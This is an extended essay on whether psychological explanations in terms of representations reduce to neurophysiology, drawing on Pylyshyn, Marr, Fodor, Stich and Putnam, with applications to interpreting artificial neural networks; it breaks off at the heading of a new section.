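# Whether explanations in terms of representations reduce to neurophysiology, and what the answer means for interpreting neural networks

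## Levels of description and what reduction would require

Psychologists explain what people do by what they believe, want and perceive, while neurophysiologists explain it by which nerve cells fire, how strongly, and what effects this has on other cells and on muscles. Whether psychological explanations reduce to neural ones is a long-standing question in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a similar question.

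Suppose a woman enters a lecture room at four o'clock because she believes someone will give a talk there. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn explained his own audience's presence this way, and he denied that this was a loose way of speaking. He argued that his listeners would have stayed away if they had not known the room or the time, or if they had thought the announcement was a practical joke, and that the list of such conditions is endless. This is a representational explanation: it accounts for behaviour by what a person's internal states are about, in this case a talk. Now suppose a physiologist has a complete record of the woman's nervous system up to that moment, knows the laws that govern nerve cells, and can use both to calculate every step she takes. Both accounts may be true, but does the physiologist's account make the representational one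 redundant?

### The calculator and the cash register

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, together with the generalisations that one can state in it. Pylyshyn introduces the idea with a calculator that prints its results. An explanation of why the printing is faint and irregular must refer to electrical and mechanical parts. The calculator also takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although it adds large numbers as quickly as small ones. The useful explanation of this difference describes the algorithm, the step-by-step method that the machine follows. If it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1, the reason may be that the designer stored that result in advance. A calculator built from quite different parts but running the same algorithm would show the same pattern of delays.

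When a user types a number and presses the root key, the machine prints what appears to be the square root. Pylyshyn treats how it does this as a question about the algorithm. But the algorithm operates on codes, and a square root is a number, so it is a further fact that the printed digits stand for the square root. To prove that the program is correct for every input, including those nobody will ever test, a mathematician has to describe the machine in terms of the numbers its codes represent.

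Pylyshyn accordingly distinguishes a physical level (biological, in an organism), a symbolic level and a semantic level, and he holds that people have all three. Biology explains why people react more slowly after a few drinks, while their beliefs and desires explain why they come to lectures. The symbolic level connects the two. On his hypothesis, the brain encodes beliefs and goals in physical symbols, and the physical form of the symbols drives behaviour. The model is formal logic, in which "P" follows from "P or Q" and "not Q" whatever the letters mean, so a machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can draw the right conclusion. The hypothesis also explains how the woman in the lecture room could have come for a talk that the organisers had cancelled without telling her. Her behaviour would have been caused by a code in her brain that stood for the talk, since a talk that never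 happens cannot cause anything. Pylyshyn argues that this account is literally true of computers, and he offers them as an existence proof. Their example establishes that a physical system can work this way but leaves open whether brains do.

The vision scientist David Marr had drawn up a similar list, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982). At the level he called computational theory, one says what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those four conditions define addition. At the level of representation and algorithm, one says how the machine adds, for example with Arabic numerals, starting from the right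 and carrying. At the level of implementation, one describes the wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm on entirely different hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so that some phenomena need an explanation at one level and others at several. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, is his example of a phenomenon that needs several. Part of the explanation must be a neural circuit with two stable states, but few people would accept an account that never mentioned the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing could depict.

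| Pylyshyn | Marr | What one describes |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Computational theory | What the states stand for (Pylyshyn); what the system computes, and why (Marr) |
| Symbolic | Representation and algorithm | Codes and the steps that operate on them |
| Physical or biological | Implementation | Circuits, cells, mechanical parts |

The table's rows match less well than it suggests, especially the top row. Marr's "why" concerns the task. The rules about piles and refunds are facts about shopping, and one could write them down without opening the machine. Pylyshyn's semantic level concerns the content of states inside the system, such as the woman's belief. Kersten, West and Brook trace the difference to purpose in *Leveling the Field*. Marr uses levels to separate different kinds of question about one system, whereas Pylyshyn posits a separate level only where there are regularities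 that the vocabulary of the level below cannot express. Pylyshyn's version therefore involves a claim about the world that Marr's does not need, and it is the version that matters for reduction.

The lists also differ in how they treat what lies between the algorithm and the physical machine. Pylyshyn's calculator sometimes gives a last digit that differs from the result worked out by hand, because of the size of its storage registers. Register size is not part of the algorithm, nor is it a physical property, since physically different machines can share it. Pylyshyn calls this the architecture and places it between the symbolic and the physical. Marr's three levels do not include a separate level for it, although his earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, including one at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms".

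The philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991) makes a more damaging complaint in *Marr's Three Levels*. He argues that both lists conflate two changes of description. One is a change of grain, which breaks a component into smaller components. The other is a change of context, which replaces a description of a part's role in a larger whole with a description of its own local properties. The context can change while the grain stays the same. The same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, and one can redescribe the choke as a valve without breaking it into parts. The number of levels of grain in a system therefore has to be found by investigation, and it need not be three.

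In his terms, moving from the belief of the woman in the lecture room to her neurons changes the grain and also drops the context, because a belief about a talk consists partly in how a state of her brain relates to something outside it. A reduction of psychology would have to handle both changes at once, and even a complete record of her nervous system covers only what is inside her body.

### Reduction as derivation

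The classical account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel treats reduction as a kind of explanation, in which one theory reduces to another if its laws can be derived from the other's. When the two theories use different vocabularies, the derivation needs extra premises, called bridge laws, to connect their terms. For example, the word "belief" does not occur in neurophysiology, so no theorem about beliefs will follow from neurophysiology alone.

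In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor stated the requirement for reduction as a schema. He calls every science except basic physics a special science, so economics and psychology both count. Let S₁ and S₂ be categories of a special science, and P₁ and P₂ categories of the lower-level science. "→" means roughly "brings about", and "↔" means that whatever falls under one category falls under the other.

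- Law of the special science: S₁ → S₂
- Bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂
- Law of the lower science: P₁ → P₂

The law S₁ → S₂ reduces if bridge laws link S₁ to P₁ and S₂ to P₂, and P₁ → P₂ is a law of the lower science. A whole science reduces if all its laws do. Fodor wrote the schema for reduction to physics, but he expected that psychology, if it reduced to physics at all, would do so by way of neurology. The same conditions apply to each step.

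In the lecture-room case, let S₁ be the state of wanting to hear a talk and believing that it will take place in a certain room at a certain time, and let S₂ be going to that room at that time. The psychological law is that anyone in S₁ comes to be in S₂, though Fodor grants that such laws have exceptions, since people fall ill or lose their way. Let P₁ and P₂ be kinds of neural event. Anyone in S₁ is in P₁, by one bridge law. Anyone in P₁ comes to be in P₂, by a law of neurophysiology. Anyone in P₂ is in S₂, by the other bridge law. The psychological law therefore follows from neurophysiology and the bridge laws.

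This is a demanding requirement, because P₁ and P₂ must be kinds, meaning categories that appear in the laws or reliable generalisations of the lower science. Many true descriptions don't pick out kinds. Fodor's example is the property of having travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which many objects have but which appears in no scientific law. The bridge laws must also hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Someone could in principle list every neural state that anyone has ever been in while believing that a talk was about to start. The list would match the belief perfectly so far, but it would not be a bridge law, because we could infer nothing from it about the next person to form the belief.

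Fodor concedes that his version of reduction is stronger than the one many philosophers of science hold. Nagel suggested that a bridge principle might state a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact, and he later allowed reductions to rely on approximation. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* keeps the two-way form of the bridge principles but denies that they are laws of nature. Marr describes a still looser relation, using the example of a bottle of gas. Physicists relate its temperature, pressure and density without writing an equation for each particle, and then try to show that the large-scale and small-scale descriptions are consistent in principle. Proving that psychology has no bridge laws of Fodor's kind would refute reduction in the classical sense, but ruling out the looser relations would take separate arguments.

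### Particular events and kinds of event

If the "↔" in a bridge law means only that two things always occur together, a dualist could accept the schema and add that mental events accompany neural events without being neural events. Fodor rules this out by reading bridge laws as identities between events, so each event of someone's being in S₁ is an event of that person's being in P₁, and vice versa.

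Token physicalism is the view that every particular event that any science describes is a physical event. On this view, the woman's believing, that afternoon, that there would be a talk at four was a physical event in her brain. Type physicalism is the view that every property that appears in the laws of any science is a physical property, so that believing such a thing would itself be a physical property that all who believe it share. Type physicalism implies token physicalism, on the usual assumption that an event is something's having a property at a time, but token physicalism does not imply type physicalism. In Fodor's analysis, classical reduction requires token physicalism and also requires that, for each kind in the special science, the lower science have a kind that covers the same events.

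Nearly everyone in the debate accepts token physicalism. Pylyshyn mentions in passing that most people assume only physical things can be causes, and he relies on that assumption himself. The dispute is over whether psychological kinds match neurophysiological kinds. Pylyshyn argues that neurophysiology would miss generalisations that psychology captures, and Fodor adds that physically different systems may realise the same psychological kind.

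The distinction between token physicalism and reduction matters in practice, because we could have good evidence that mental events are neural events without discovering matching kinds. Fodor asks us to imagine that physiologists find a neural event at the same time and place as every psychological event, but that psychological events of one kind go with neural events of many kinds. He also supposes that neurophysiology explains why these different neural events all have the effects by which psychologists classify them. This would be as good a reason to accept token physicalism as matching kinds would be, but it would count against reduction. Fodor suspected that many physiological psychologists were confident in reduction because they confused the two claims.

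The physiologist in the lecture-room story can therefore be right about every step the woman takes without having reduced anything. The record and the laws of nerve cells are enough to calculate how her legs move. Deriving the generalisation that covers both her and the man in the next row, who heard about the talk from a friend and came by bicycle, also requires the bridge laws, which the record does not contain.

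### Why neural networks are a useful test case

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers, which may encode a picture or a sentence, into another, which may encode a label or the next word. It does this in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer, or "neuron", multiplies each number x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). These outputs are called activations, and they vary with the input. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called parameters. It usually starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples, and each time shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training,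 the parameters stay fixed. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input or the task that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations.

For an artificial neural network, the equivalent of a complete physiological record is an ordinary computer file. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists as the first advantage of studying these networks that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of cells. Researchers can also change any weight or activation, rerun the network on the same input, and see what difference the change makes.

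Fodor said that even if brains were on the outside, where people could look at them, we still would not know what to look for, because we lack a theory that sorts neural events into psychological kinds. Marr similarly remarked that someone who records the behaviour of single elements in a conventional computer is unlikely to work out what any of them is for. With full access we have the P side of Fodor's schema, but we still have to propose the S side and find out whether the two correspond. That is a large part of the work in mechanistic interpretability, which *Trading places*, in The Transmitter, describes as looking for relationships between the computing elements inside a system, much as neuroscientists map the connections in a brain.

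Neural networks allow a test that is not yet possible in brains. A reductionist can say that psychologists talk about beliefs and goals only because they cannot observe enough neurons. If researchers who can read every weight still have to mention what a network represents to describe its behavior, missing data cannot be the reason, although the number of weights might be. Trained networks are also far simpler than brains, so a successful mapping in a network would show only that such a mapping is possible.

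## Pylyshyn's argument that cognitive categories cut across neural ones

Pylyshyn did not expect better recordings of neurons to make talk of beliefs and goals unnecessary. One can set out his argument in four steps:

1. People's behaviour shows reliable regularities that we can state in terms of what they see, believe and want.
2. The events that fall under any one of these regularities have no neurophysiological property in common that would explain it.
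3. Someone who describes each event only in terms of cells and muscles will therefore miss the regularity, even if every description is correct.
4. So neurophysiology cannot replace representational explanation.

The last step relies on the rule that scientists should state whatever regularities they can find. A psychologist who worked only with physiology would break that rule, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* (1998) treats the argument as a criticism of how reductionists propose to do science.

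The second step is the claim that psychology and neurophysiology cross-classify events, which means that neural events of many types can be the same belief, and neural events of a single type can be different beliefs. Pylyshyn's examples mostly concern the first possibility, the variety of neural events behind a single belief or percept.

### A poster, two lights and a telephone

Psychologists often recruit volunteers with a poster that promises money or course credit to anyone who turns up at a certain time. Pylyshyn points out that even behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning meaning, put up such posters and do not expect the layout or exact words to matter. Any sentence will work if it means the same thing to its readers, or at least leads them to the same belief. There is no limit to the number of such sentences, and they need not share any shape, length or sound,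 so "having the same meaning" is not a physical category.

Colour mixing is a simpler case. Light that looks yellow can be a single wavelength of about 580 nanometres or a mixture of 530 and 650 nanometres, and there are countless ways to make light that looks red. Any light that looks yellow, mixed with any light that looks red, produces light that looks orange. Pylyshyn concludes that the law of colour mixing is about how lights look, and that nobody could state it in terms of wavelengths.

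He makes a similar point with a line drawing of a box that people can see in two ways. Someone who sees one edge as part of the nearest face will also see a particular neighbouring edge as part of that face, and will probably see a cube. Someone who sees the face between those edges as the bottom of the object will probably see it as larger than the top, so the drawing looks like a pyramid with its point cut off. How people see one part depends on how they see another, and this holds however the experimenter presents the figure. The edges may be drawn lines, dots that stand out by jiggling among still ones, or parts of a figure glimpsed through a narrow moving slit.

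The best-known example comes from Pylyshyn's 1984 book, *Computation and Cognition*, in a passage that Campbell (1990) quotes at length in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*. A pedestrian sees a car skid and hit a pole. He hesitates, looks in on the driver's side, runs to a telephone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that he will dial another 1. The prediction depends on his having taken the scene for an accident and on his remembering the number, and it treats his movements as phoning for help.

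Pylyshyn then varies the story. If the man hears the driver's cries, or if a passer-by tells him that someone is hurt, he will still phone, although he has seen and heard different things. If his arm is in a cast, he will ask someone else to dial, so his movements will also differ. If someone has told him that a television crew will be rehearsing in the street, he will not phone, even though he sees the same scene.

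A physiologist could trace the neural events leading from the man's eyes to his finger, and Campbell accepts that this would explain why the finger twitched. It would not explain why he dialled a 1, if we think of dialling a 1 as a type of event that many different movements can count as and many different neural histories can cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each physiological explanation links one way of learning the number with one way of finding out about the emergency and one sequence of muscle contractions.

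### How much the examples show about neurons

These examples show that the wordings of the posters have no physical property in common, but not that their readers' brains have none. All these readers have come to believe that they can earn some money on Thursday, and that belief may have a common neural form, at least within one person.

Lights that match in colour do have such a property in common. The human eye has three kinds of cone, cells that respond to different ranges of wavelengths. A light of 580 nanometres looks the same as a suitable mixture of 530 and 650 because both have the same effect on each kind of cone. Someone who knows how strongly each light excites each kind of cone can predict which mixtures will match, without mentioning how any of the lights look. A physiological vocabulary therefore suits the law of colour mixing much better than the vocabulary of wavelengths does.

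According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Patricia Churchland made a general reply along these lines in 1986. She suggested that neuroscientists can construct their own functional theories, at a level between the physiology of single cells and cognitive psychology. At that level they might find a property that all instances of a psychological state share, however much the cells differ. Nobody has identified such a property for the belief that there has been an accident, and people can acquire that belief in far more varied ways than they can make yellow light. Pylyshyn's second step therefore needs evidence about how much the neural states behind one belief vary between people and within one person over time.

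Full cross-classification also requires neural states of the same type to differ in content. The television rehearsal example does not show this, although Pylyshyn describes the two situations as physically identical. The scene in the street is the same, but a man who has heard about the rehearsal has a memory that an uninformed man lacks, so their brains differ.

Electronic circuits illustrate this better. Campbell tabulates the inputs and outputs of a set of circuits twice, reading them once as sentences and once as binary numbers. A circuit might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the circuit works out whether two sentences are both true. If a high voltage stands for the digit 1 and a low one for 0, the same circuit multiplies two digits, since 1 × 1 = 1 and the other products are all 0. The physical states are the same under both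 readings, and what they stand for depends on what the circuit is connected to and what people use it for.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a corresponding case for thoughts. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition from water. Suppose a woman on Earth has a duplicate there whose brain is in the same state. The woman on Earth has thoughts about water, while her duplicate has thoughts about the other liquid. Some philosophers, including Fodor in the 1980s, have distinguished this "wide" content from a "narrow" content that the duplicates share. If psychologists need only narrow content, then two brains in the same state always share their contents, and the cross-classification runs in only one direction. Pylyshyn's argument would still hold, because it requires only that many neural types fall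 under one belief.

### Regularities that come from content and regularities that come from construction

Many regularities in behaviour come from how an organism is built, and Pylyshyn needs a way to distinguish these from regularities that come from what it represents. He explains his method with an imaginary box that sends electrical spikes along a wire. Single and double spikes often occur side by side, and the double spike nearly always comes first. The single spike comes first only after two long-short pairs. Anyone could write a program that reproduces this pattern, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the box works.

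Pylyshyn then reveals that the box is transmitting English words in Morse code. A single spike is the letter e, a double spike is i, and two long-short pairs are c, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmits French or German instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is the same.

An engineer with a complete circuit diagram could calculate every spike from the incoming message and still not know why i usually comes before e. The engineer's account of the box is complete, but English spelling explains the order of the letters, and the engineer can discover this only by finding out what the spikes stand for.

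For people, the counterpart of changing the language is changing what they believe. In his 1980 paper *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn called a function cognitively impenetrable if goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence it. He assigned such functions to the mind's fixed capacities, which he called its "functional architecture". A regularity is cognitively penetrable if changing what a person believes or wants can alter it in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs or goals. For example, most readers take "he" to mean John in "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it". If they learn that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they may take "he" to mean Fred. Pylyshyn inferred that their reading of the pronoun depends on what they know about books and gifts, even though they notice no reasoning.

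Pylyshyn applied the test to a well-known experiment on mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, focus on one place in their image of it, and press a button once they could "see" a second place. They took longer when the second place was further away on the map. Most researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of mental space, which would be a fact about architecture. Pylyshyn and his colleagues used a map on which one light went off whenever another came on. They asked people to imagine the map and press a button when they could see the newly lit place, and the response times were no longer related to distance. Pylyshyn concluded that people in the original experiment had taken longer over greater distances because they knew what happens when one scans a real map and were recreating it in their imagination. The result shows that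 distance does not always affect response times, but it does not rule out a spatial layout, since people might be able to jump across one.

The test is awkward for some of Pylyshyn's own examples. He grants that the laws of colour mixing are immutable properties of the visual system. Only the colour that people imagine where a yellow disc overlaps a red one depends on what they remember, and they can make it any colour they like. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), he argued that visual perception is cognitively impenetrable, and LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* reports that he does not count visual processes as cognitive at all. His position is consistent, because a fixed law may still be a law about representations, but one would expect a fixed law of vision to have a neural explanation. The poster and the accident therefore support his argument better than the lights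 and the box drawing do, because in the first two a new piece of information is enough to change what people do.

The test also assumes that we can tell a change in what a system knows from a change in how it is built. This is easy for the Morse-code box, whose message is separate from its wiring, but harder for a brain, because learning a fact alters the connections between neurons. Artificial neural networks raise the same difficulty, since training stores what the network learns in the same weights that determine how it processes input.

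### Whether belief-desire psychology is true

So far we have assumed that there are true generalisations about beliefs and desires. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that there may not be. He regarded everyday psychology as a theory that could be as mistaken as alchemy. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone catches a ball on the run, that it has made little progress since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits poorly with what we know about human beings from other sciences. His position is called eliminative materialism because he thought neuroscience might eventually eliminate beliefs and desires from our account of the mind instead of reducing them to something neural.

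Churchland also answered those who defend psychology on the ground that its categories do not match neural ones. An alchemist could have protected a false theory in the same way, by saying that the spirits he attributed to metals were functional states, which different kinds of matter could realise in different ways, so nobody should expect to find them in chemistry. A mismatch between a theory's categories and those of a more basic science may mean that the theory is independent, but it may also mean that the theory is wrong.

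The best reply is that everyday psychology's predictions succeed. Anyone can predict where a lecture audience will be, and Pylyshyn asks how often scientific psychology does as well. He argues that nobody can make such predictions without the word "believes" and words for what people believe. He would also be unmoved by the list of things that everyday psychology does not explain, since he remarks that physicists do not consider it a failure that they cannot explain why some parts of a table are dustier than others. Successful predictions do not prove that a theory is true, and ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with a false one. But any theory that replaced belief-desire psychology would have to explain why the old theory's predictions are right so often, and nobody has yet produced such a theory.

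Pylyshyn does not defend all of everyday psychology. He thinks psychologists will very likely have to give up categories such as "voluntary" and "conscious". Campbell adds that cognitive psychologists have produced a great deal of work on representations without mentioning beliefs or desires. So even if Churchland is right about beliefs, other generalisations about what people represent may survive, and these would be enough for the first step of Pylyshyn's argument.

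Campbell is more sceptical about how independent the generalisations are. He doubts that any psychological law is free of exceptions. Even Pavlov's laws of conditioning fail for people with certain brain injuries, or for anyone who has just received a large dose of microwaves. Stating exactly when a psychological law holds requires terms from neurology or physics. Psychologists therefore need neurophysiologists to tell them where their laws stop applying, but this doesn't enable neurophysiologists to state the laws themselves.

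### Keeping the symbols and dropping the content

The philosopher Stephen Stich made a less drastic proposal in 1983, which he called the syntactic theory of mind. He suggested that psychologists should describe mental states only by the form of the symbols that, on Pylyshyn's account, drive behaviour, and leave out what the symbols are about.

Campbell shows how such a theory might deal with the man who witnesses the accident. One can simplify his version as follows:

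- Seeing the crash puts the man in relation B to a formula P.
- He already stands in relation D to the formula "if P then Q".
- The forms of these two formulas cause him to stand in relation D to Q.
- Further formulas that he already has in his head connect Q with the movements of dialling 911.

We would normally call B believing and D desiring, and read P as "there has been an accident" and Q as "I help", but these readings are not part of the theory. Cries for help, or the words of a passer-by, would also put the man in relation B to P. A single generalisation therefore covers all the cases without any reference to content.

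Stich left out content because he thought it sorts people in ways that are useless to psychology. Campbell reports that Stich described cases like Twin Earth, in which we might know all about two people's behaviour, bodies and surroundings and still be unsure whether they have the same belief. The woman on Earth and her duplicate reach for a glass in the same way when they are thirsty, although one wants water and the other wants something else. This difference in content does not affect the movements that a psychologist would want to explain.

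Pylyshyn had answered a suggestion of this kind in 1980, with the example of Mary, who runs out of a smoke-filled building. He argued that we do not explain her behaviour by saying that certain expressions went through her mind according to certain rules. That account does not explain why those expressions make her leave instead of doing something else, or why she would also have run out if she had heard the alarm or if someone had telephoned to say that the building was on fire. These circumstances are alike in that Mary takes each of them to mean that there is a fire.

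Campbell finds this reply unconvincing because a syntactic theorist can also say what the circumstances have in common. Each of them puts Mary in the same relation to the same formula. Why they do so depends on her senses and her other mental states, and saying that she interprets them all as signs of fire only redescribes the result.

Campbell is right about what happens once the formula is in Mary's head, but his answer explains less well how it gets there. Suppose a colleague pushes a note about the fire under her door, or a neighbour shouts up to her in Spanish, which she speaks. We can predict that both events will produce the formula if we know that it stands for the building being on fire. We could not predict this from a list of the events that have produced it so far, because a note and a shout do not resemble smoke. A complete enough account of Mary's eyes, ears and memory would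 let us predict the effect of each new event, but only one event at a time, which is the loss of generality Pylyshyn objected to.

A related objection comes from computers, which Pylyshyn uses as his model. LibreTexts argues that in the computer simulations classical cognitive scientists build, the regularities at the level of meaning follow from the rules for manipulating symbols. The philosopher John Haugeland gave the example of arithmetic, where anyone who follows the formal rules gets true answers. If such models work this way, any regularity we can capture in terms of meaning can also be captured in terms of symbols. The vocabulary of meaning would then be a convenient summary, and Pylyshyn's semantic level would not be independent of his symbolic one.

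The answers follow from the rules, but whether they are true depends on what the numerals stand for. If we took "2" to mean three and "3" to mean two, and changed nothing else, the rules would still produce "2 + 2 = 4", but it would now mean that three plus three is four, which is false. We can therefore predict what the machine will print without mentioning numbers, but we have to mention them to explain why people adopted these rules rather than others.

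Contents and symbols probably do not correspond one to one, either. Campbell notes that symbols of different forms might have the same content even if symbols of the same form always do. Generalisations about content would then group together states that a syntactic theory separates. He argues against this possibility with a dilemma. If the difference in form affects how people think and act, then two people could share a belief and yet do completely different things. If it has no such effect, we have no reason to count it as a difference in form. The dilemma overlooks differences with small effects. A clerk who adds in Roman numerals and one who adds in Arabic numerals will work at different speeds and make different mistakes, but will usually arrive at the same total. Their answers stand for the same number, although the marks on the paper are different.

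If Stich is right, the fourth step of Pylyshyn's argument fails, because psychologists could replace representational explanations with explanations in terms of symbols. But that replacement would not help anyone who hopes to reduce psychology to neurophysiology. As the calculator example suggests, symbolic types may cut across physical types just as beliefs do, so explanations in terms of symbols might be no easier to state in terms of neurons.

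### The dispute over what neural networks implement

Pylyshyn and Stich both write as if the head contains symbols that combine according to rules. In the 1980s, researchers called connectionists built models of the mind from artificial neural networks, many of which contained nothing that looked like such a symbol. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988).

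Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument concerns systematicity, their term for the way thoughts come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts consist of symbols, this is easy to explain, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order, so a mind that can build one can build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that connectionists recognise only one basic relation between the nodes of a network, which is that activity in one node causes or suppresses activity in another. If one node stands for the thought that John loves Mary, nothing about the network requires it to have another for the thought that Mary loves John. A designer could just as easily leave that node out as add it, so if human minds were networks of this kind, it would be a coincidence that human thought is systematic.

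Connectionists could respond by building a network whose activity carries out operations on structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that this might be possible, but said such a network would explain only how the brain implements a symbolic mind. The explanation would belong to the physical or biological level and leave psychological theory unchanged. Pylyshyn still held this view in 1998, when he wrote that schemes designed to look like the nervous system resemble it only superficially and need a further layer of language-like symbols before they can reason.

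Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, rejected this choice in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). In the networks he described, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The equations for how these activations change describe the network precisely. Rules about symbols or concepts describe its behaviour only approximately, much as Newton's laws approximate the more exact account given by quantum mechanics. Such a network does not implement the symbolic rules, because they are not strictly true of it.

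One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current will rise or fall if a resistance increases. The network contains many weak constraints on which changes can go together, and it settles into a state that satisfies as many of them as possible. Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage and resistance, is not stated anywhere in the network. But if the question is well posed and the network has enough time to settle, its answers conform to the law, and an observer might think it was applying it. If the question is inconsistent or time is short, the network still produces an answer, but the answer may violate the law.

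Smolensky's view affects the third step of Pylyshyn's argument, the claim that a lower-level description omits the generalisation. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a symbolic theory can be exact at its own level, and facts about neurons matter to it mainly when the machinery fails or runs out of capacity. If Smolensky is right, the symbolic theory is useful but inexact, and someone who knows the lower-level equations can explain both why it usually works and where it goes wrong. Such an explanation is close to the approximate reduction that Nagel later allowed.

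However, Smolensky still relies on representation. To say that his network's answers conform to Ohm's law, he first has to specify which patterns of activation stand for a rise in current and which for a fall, because the equations do not contain this information.

A system's mistakes are evidence about which side is right. If the system follows symbolic rules exactly, its mistakes should look like slips in applying them, such as forgetting to carry a digit in a sum. If the rules are approximations, mistakes should become more common as the constraints conflict more strongly, and the equations should predict which mistakes the system will make. In 1988, nobody could run this comparison on a human brain because nobody knew its equations.

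## Multiple realisability and the evidence for it

Pylyshyn's argument depends on one belief having many different neural forms. A higher-level kind is multiply realisable if lower-level states of different kinds can constitute it, and multiply realised if they actually do. Clocks are both, since some run on a pendulum and others on a quartz crystal. The same is harder to establish for pain, hunger or belief, and philosophers first argued for it by comparing species.

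### Pain in an octopus

In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is identical to H₂O. Putnam worked out what this would require in *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967). Someone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find a physical and chemical state that an organism is in if, and only if, it is in pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of this state (Putnam has no doubt that octopuses, which are molluscs, feel pain), and any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain must be incapable of it. If any extraterrestrial animals feel pain, a law of nature must guarantee that they are in this state too.

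Putnam granted that evolution might have arrived at a single physical state for pain, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly the same structure. But identity theorists claim that every psychological state is a single physical state, and one exception would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, for example, has a different physical basis in an octopus than in a mammal. An identity theorist could declare that "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" is one physical state, but Putnam did not think anyone had to take this seriously.

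Putnam proposes instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. He describes an organism with a table that gives the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory input. Organisms made of different materials can fit the same table. We infer that an animal is thirsty when it seeks water and stops once it has drunk enough, and he argues that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar chemistry.

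This is an argument from plausibility. Putnam did not compare measurements of a hungry octopus's brain with those of a hungry mammal's, and he assumed that both animals are in the same psychological state. He acknowledged that our way of identifying hunger ensures only a rough similarity between species, and later critics asked whether that is enough.

### Money and Gresham's law

Fodor extended the argument from psychology to the other special sciences. His main example is Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. If shopkeepers must accept debased coins at the same value as sound ones, people will spend the debased coins and keep the sound ones. Fodor assumes for the sake of argument that the law is true, and says any other true generalisation in economics would serve as well.

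Every monetary exchange is a physical event and has some description in physics. But people have paid with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered all these events would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or". A bridge law has to link monetary exchange to a physical kind, and it is very unlikely that any law of physics includes the property of being a transfer of beads, a transfer of printed paper or a signature. The interesting things that monetary exchanges have in common are the ones economists discover.

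Fodor then imagines an immortal physicist who waits until the end of history and finds a physical description that fits every monetary exchange that ever took place, and nothing else. Like the list of every neural state that has so far accompanied a belief, this description would not give us a bridge law, because we could learn nothing from it about exchanges that could have happened but did not, such as payments in currencies that nobody ever invented.

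Fodor thought psychology was probably in the same position. When he wrote, firm data supported only the roughest matches between types of psychological state and types of neurological state. He suggested that the nervous system may achieve the same psychological end by many neurological means, as the psychologist Karl Lashley had believed. He also thought it increasingly likely that machines could have psychological states. Such machines would have no neurons, so even if every human belief matched a neural kind, the match would not be a law.

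A reductionist might ask what is wrong with a law that contains "or". If one neural state always causes a certain movement, and another neural state always causes a different movement, it follows that whenever either state occurs, one of the two movements will occur. Fodor accepts the inference but denies that its conclusion is a law. Sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and friction produces heat. Both are laws, but nobody thinks it is a further law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. (Jaegwon Kim later turned a similar point, about jade, against the special sciences themselves.)

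Fodor therefore requires only that each particular exchange work through some physical mechanism, which may differ from one exchange to the next. This variation also explains why the laws of special sciences have exceptions. If one of the many physical states that realise a kind lacks the usual effect, the special science's law fails in that case, although no law of physics does. Economists could avoid these exceptions by treating every physically different monetary system as a separate kind, but they would then have no generalisations about money left.

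Money is an unusually good example for Fodor because people can turn almost anything into money by agreeing to accept it, whereas they cannot turn a brain state into hunger by agreement. Polger and Shapiro point out in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that even if multiple realisation were common in economics, this would not establish the independence of psychology, so we still need evidence about brains.

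### Many-to-one and many-to-many

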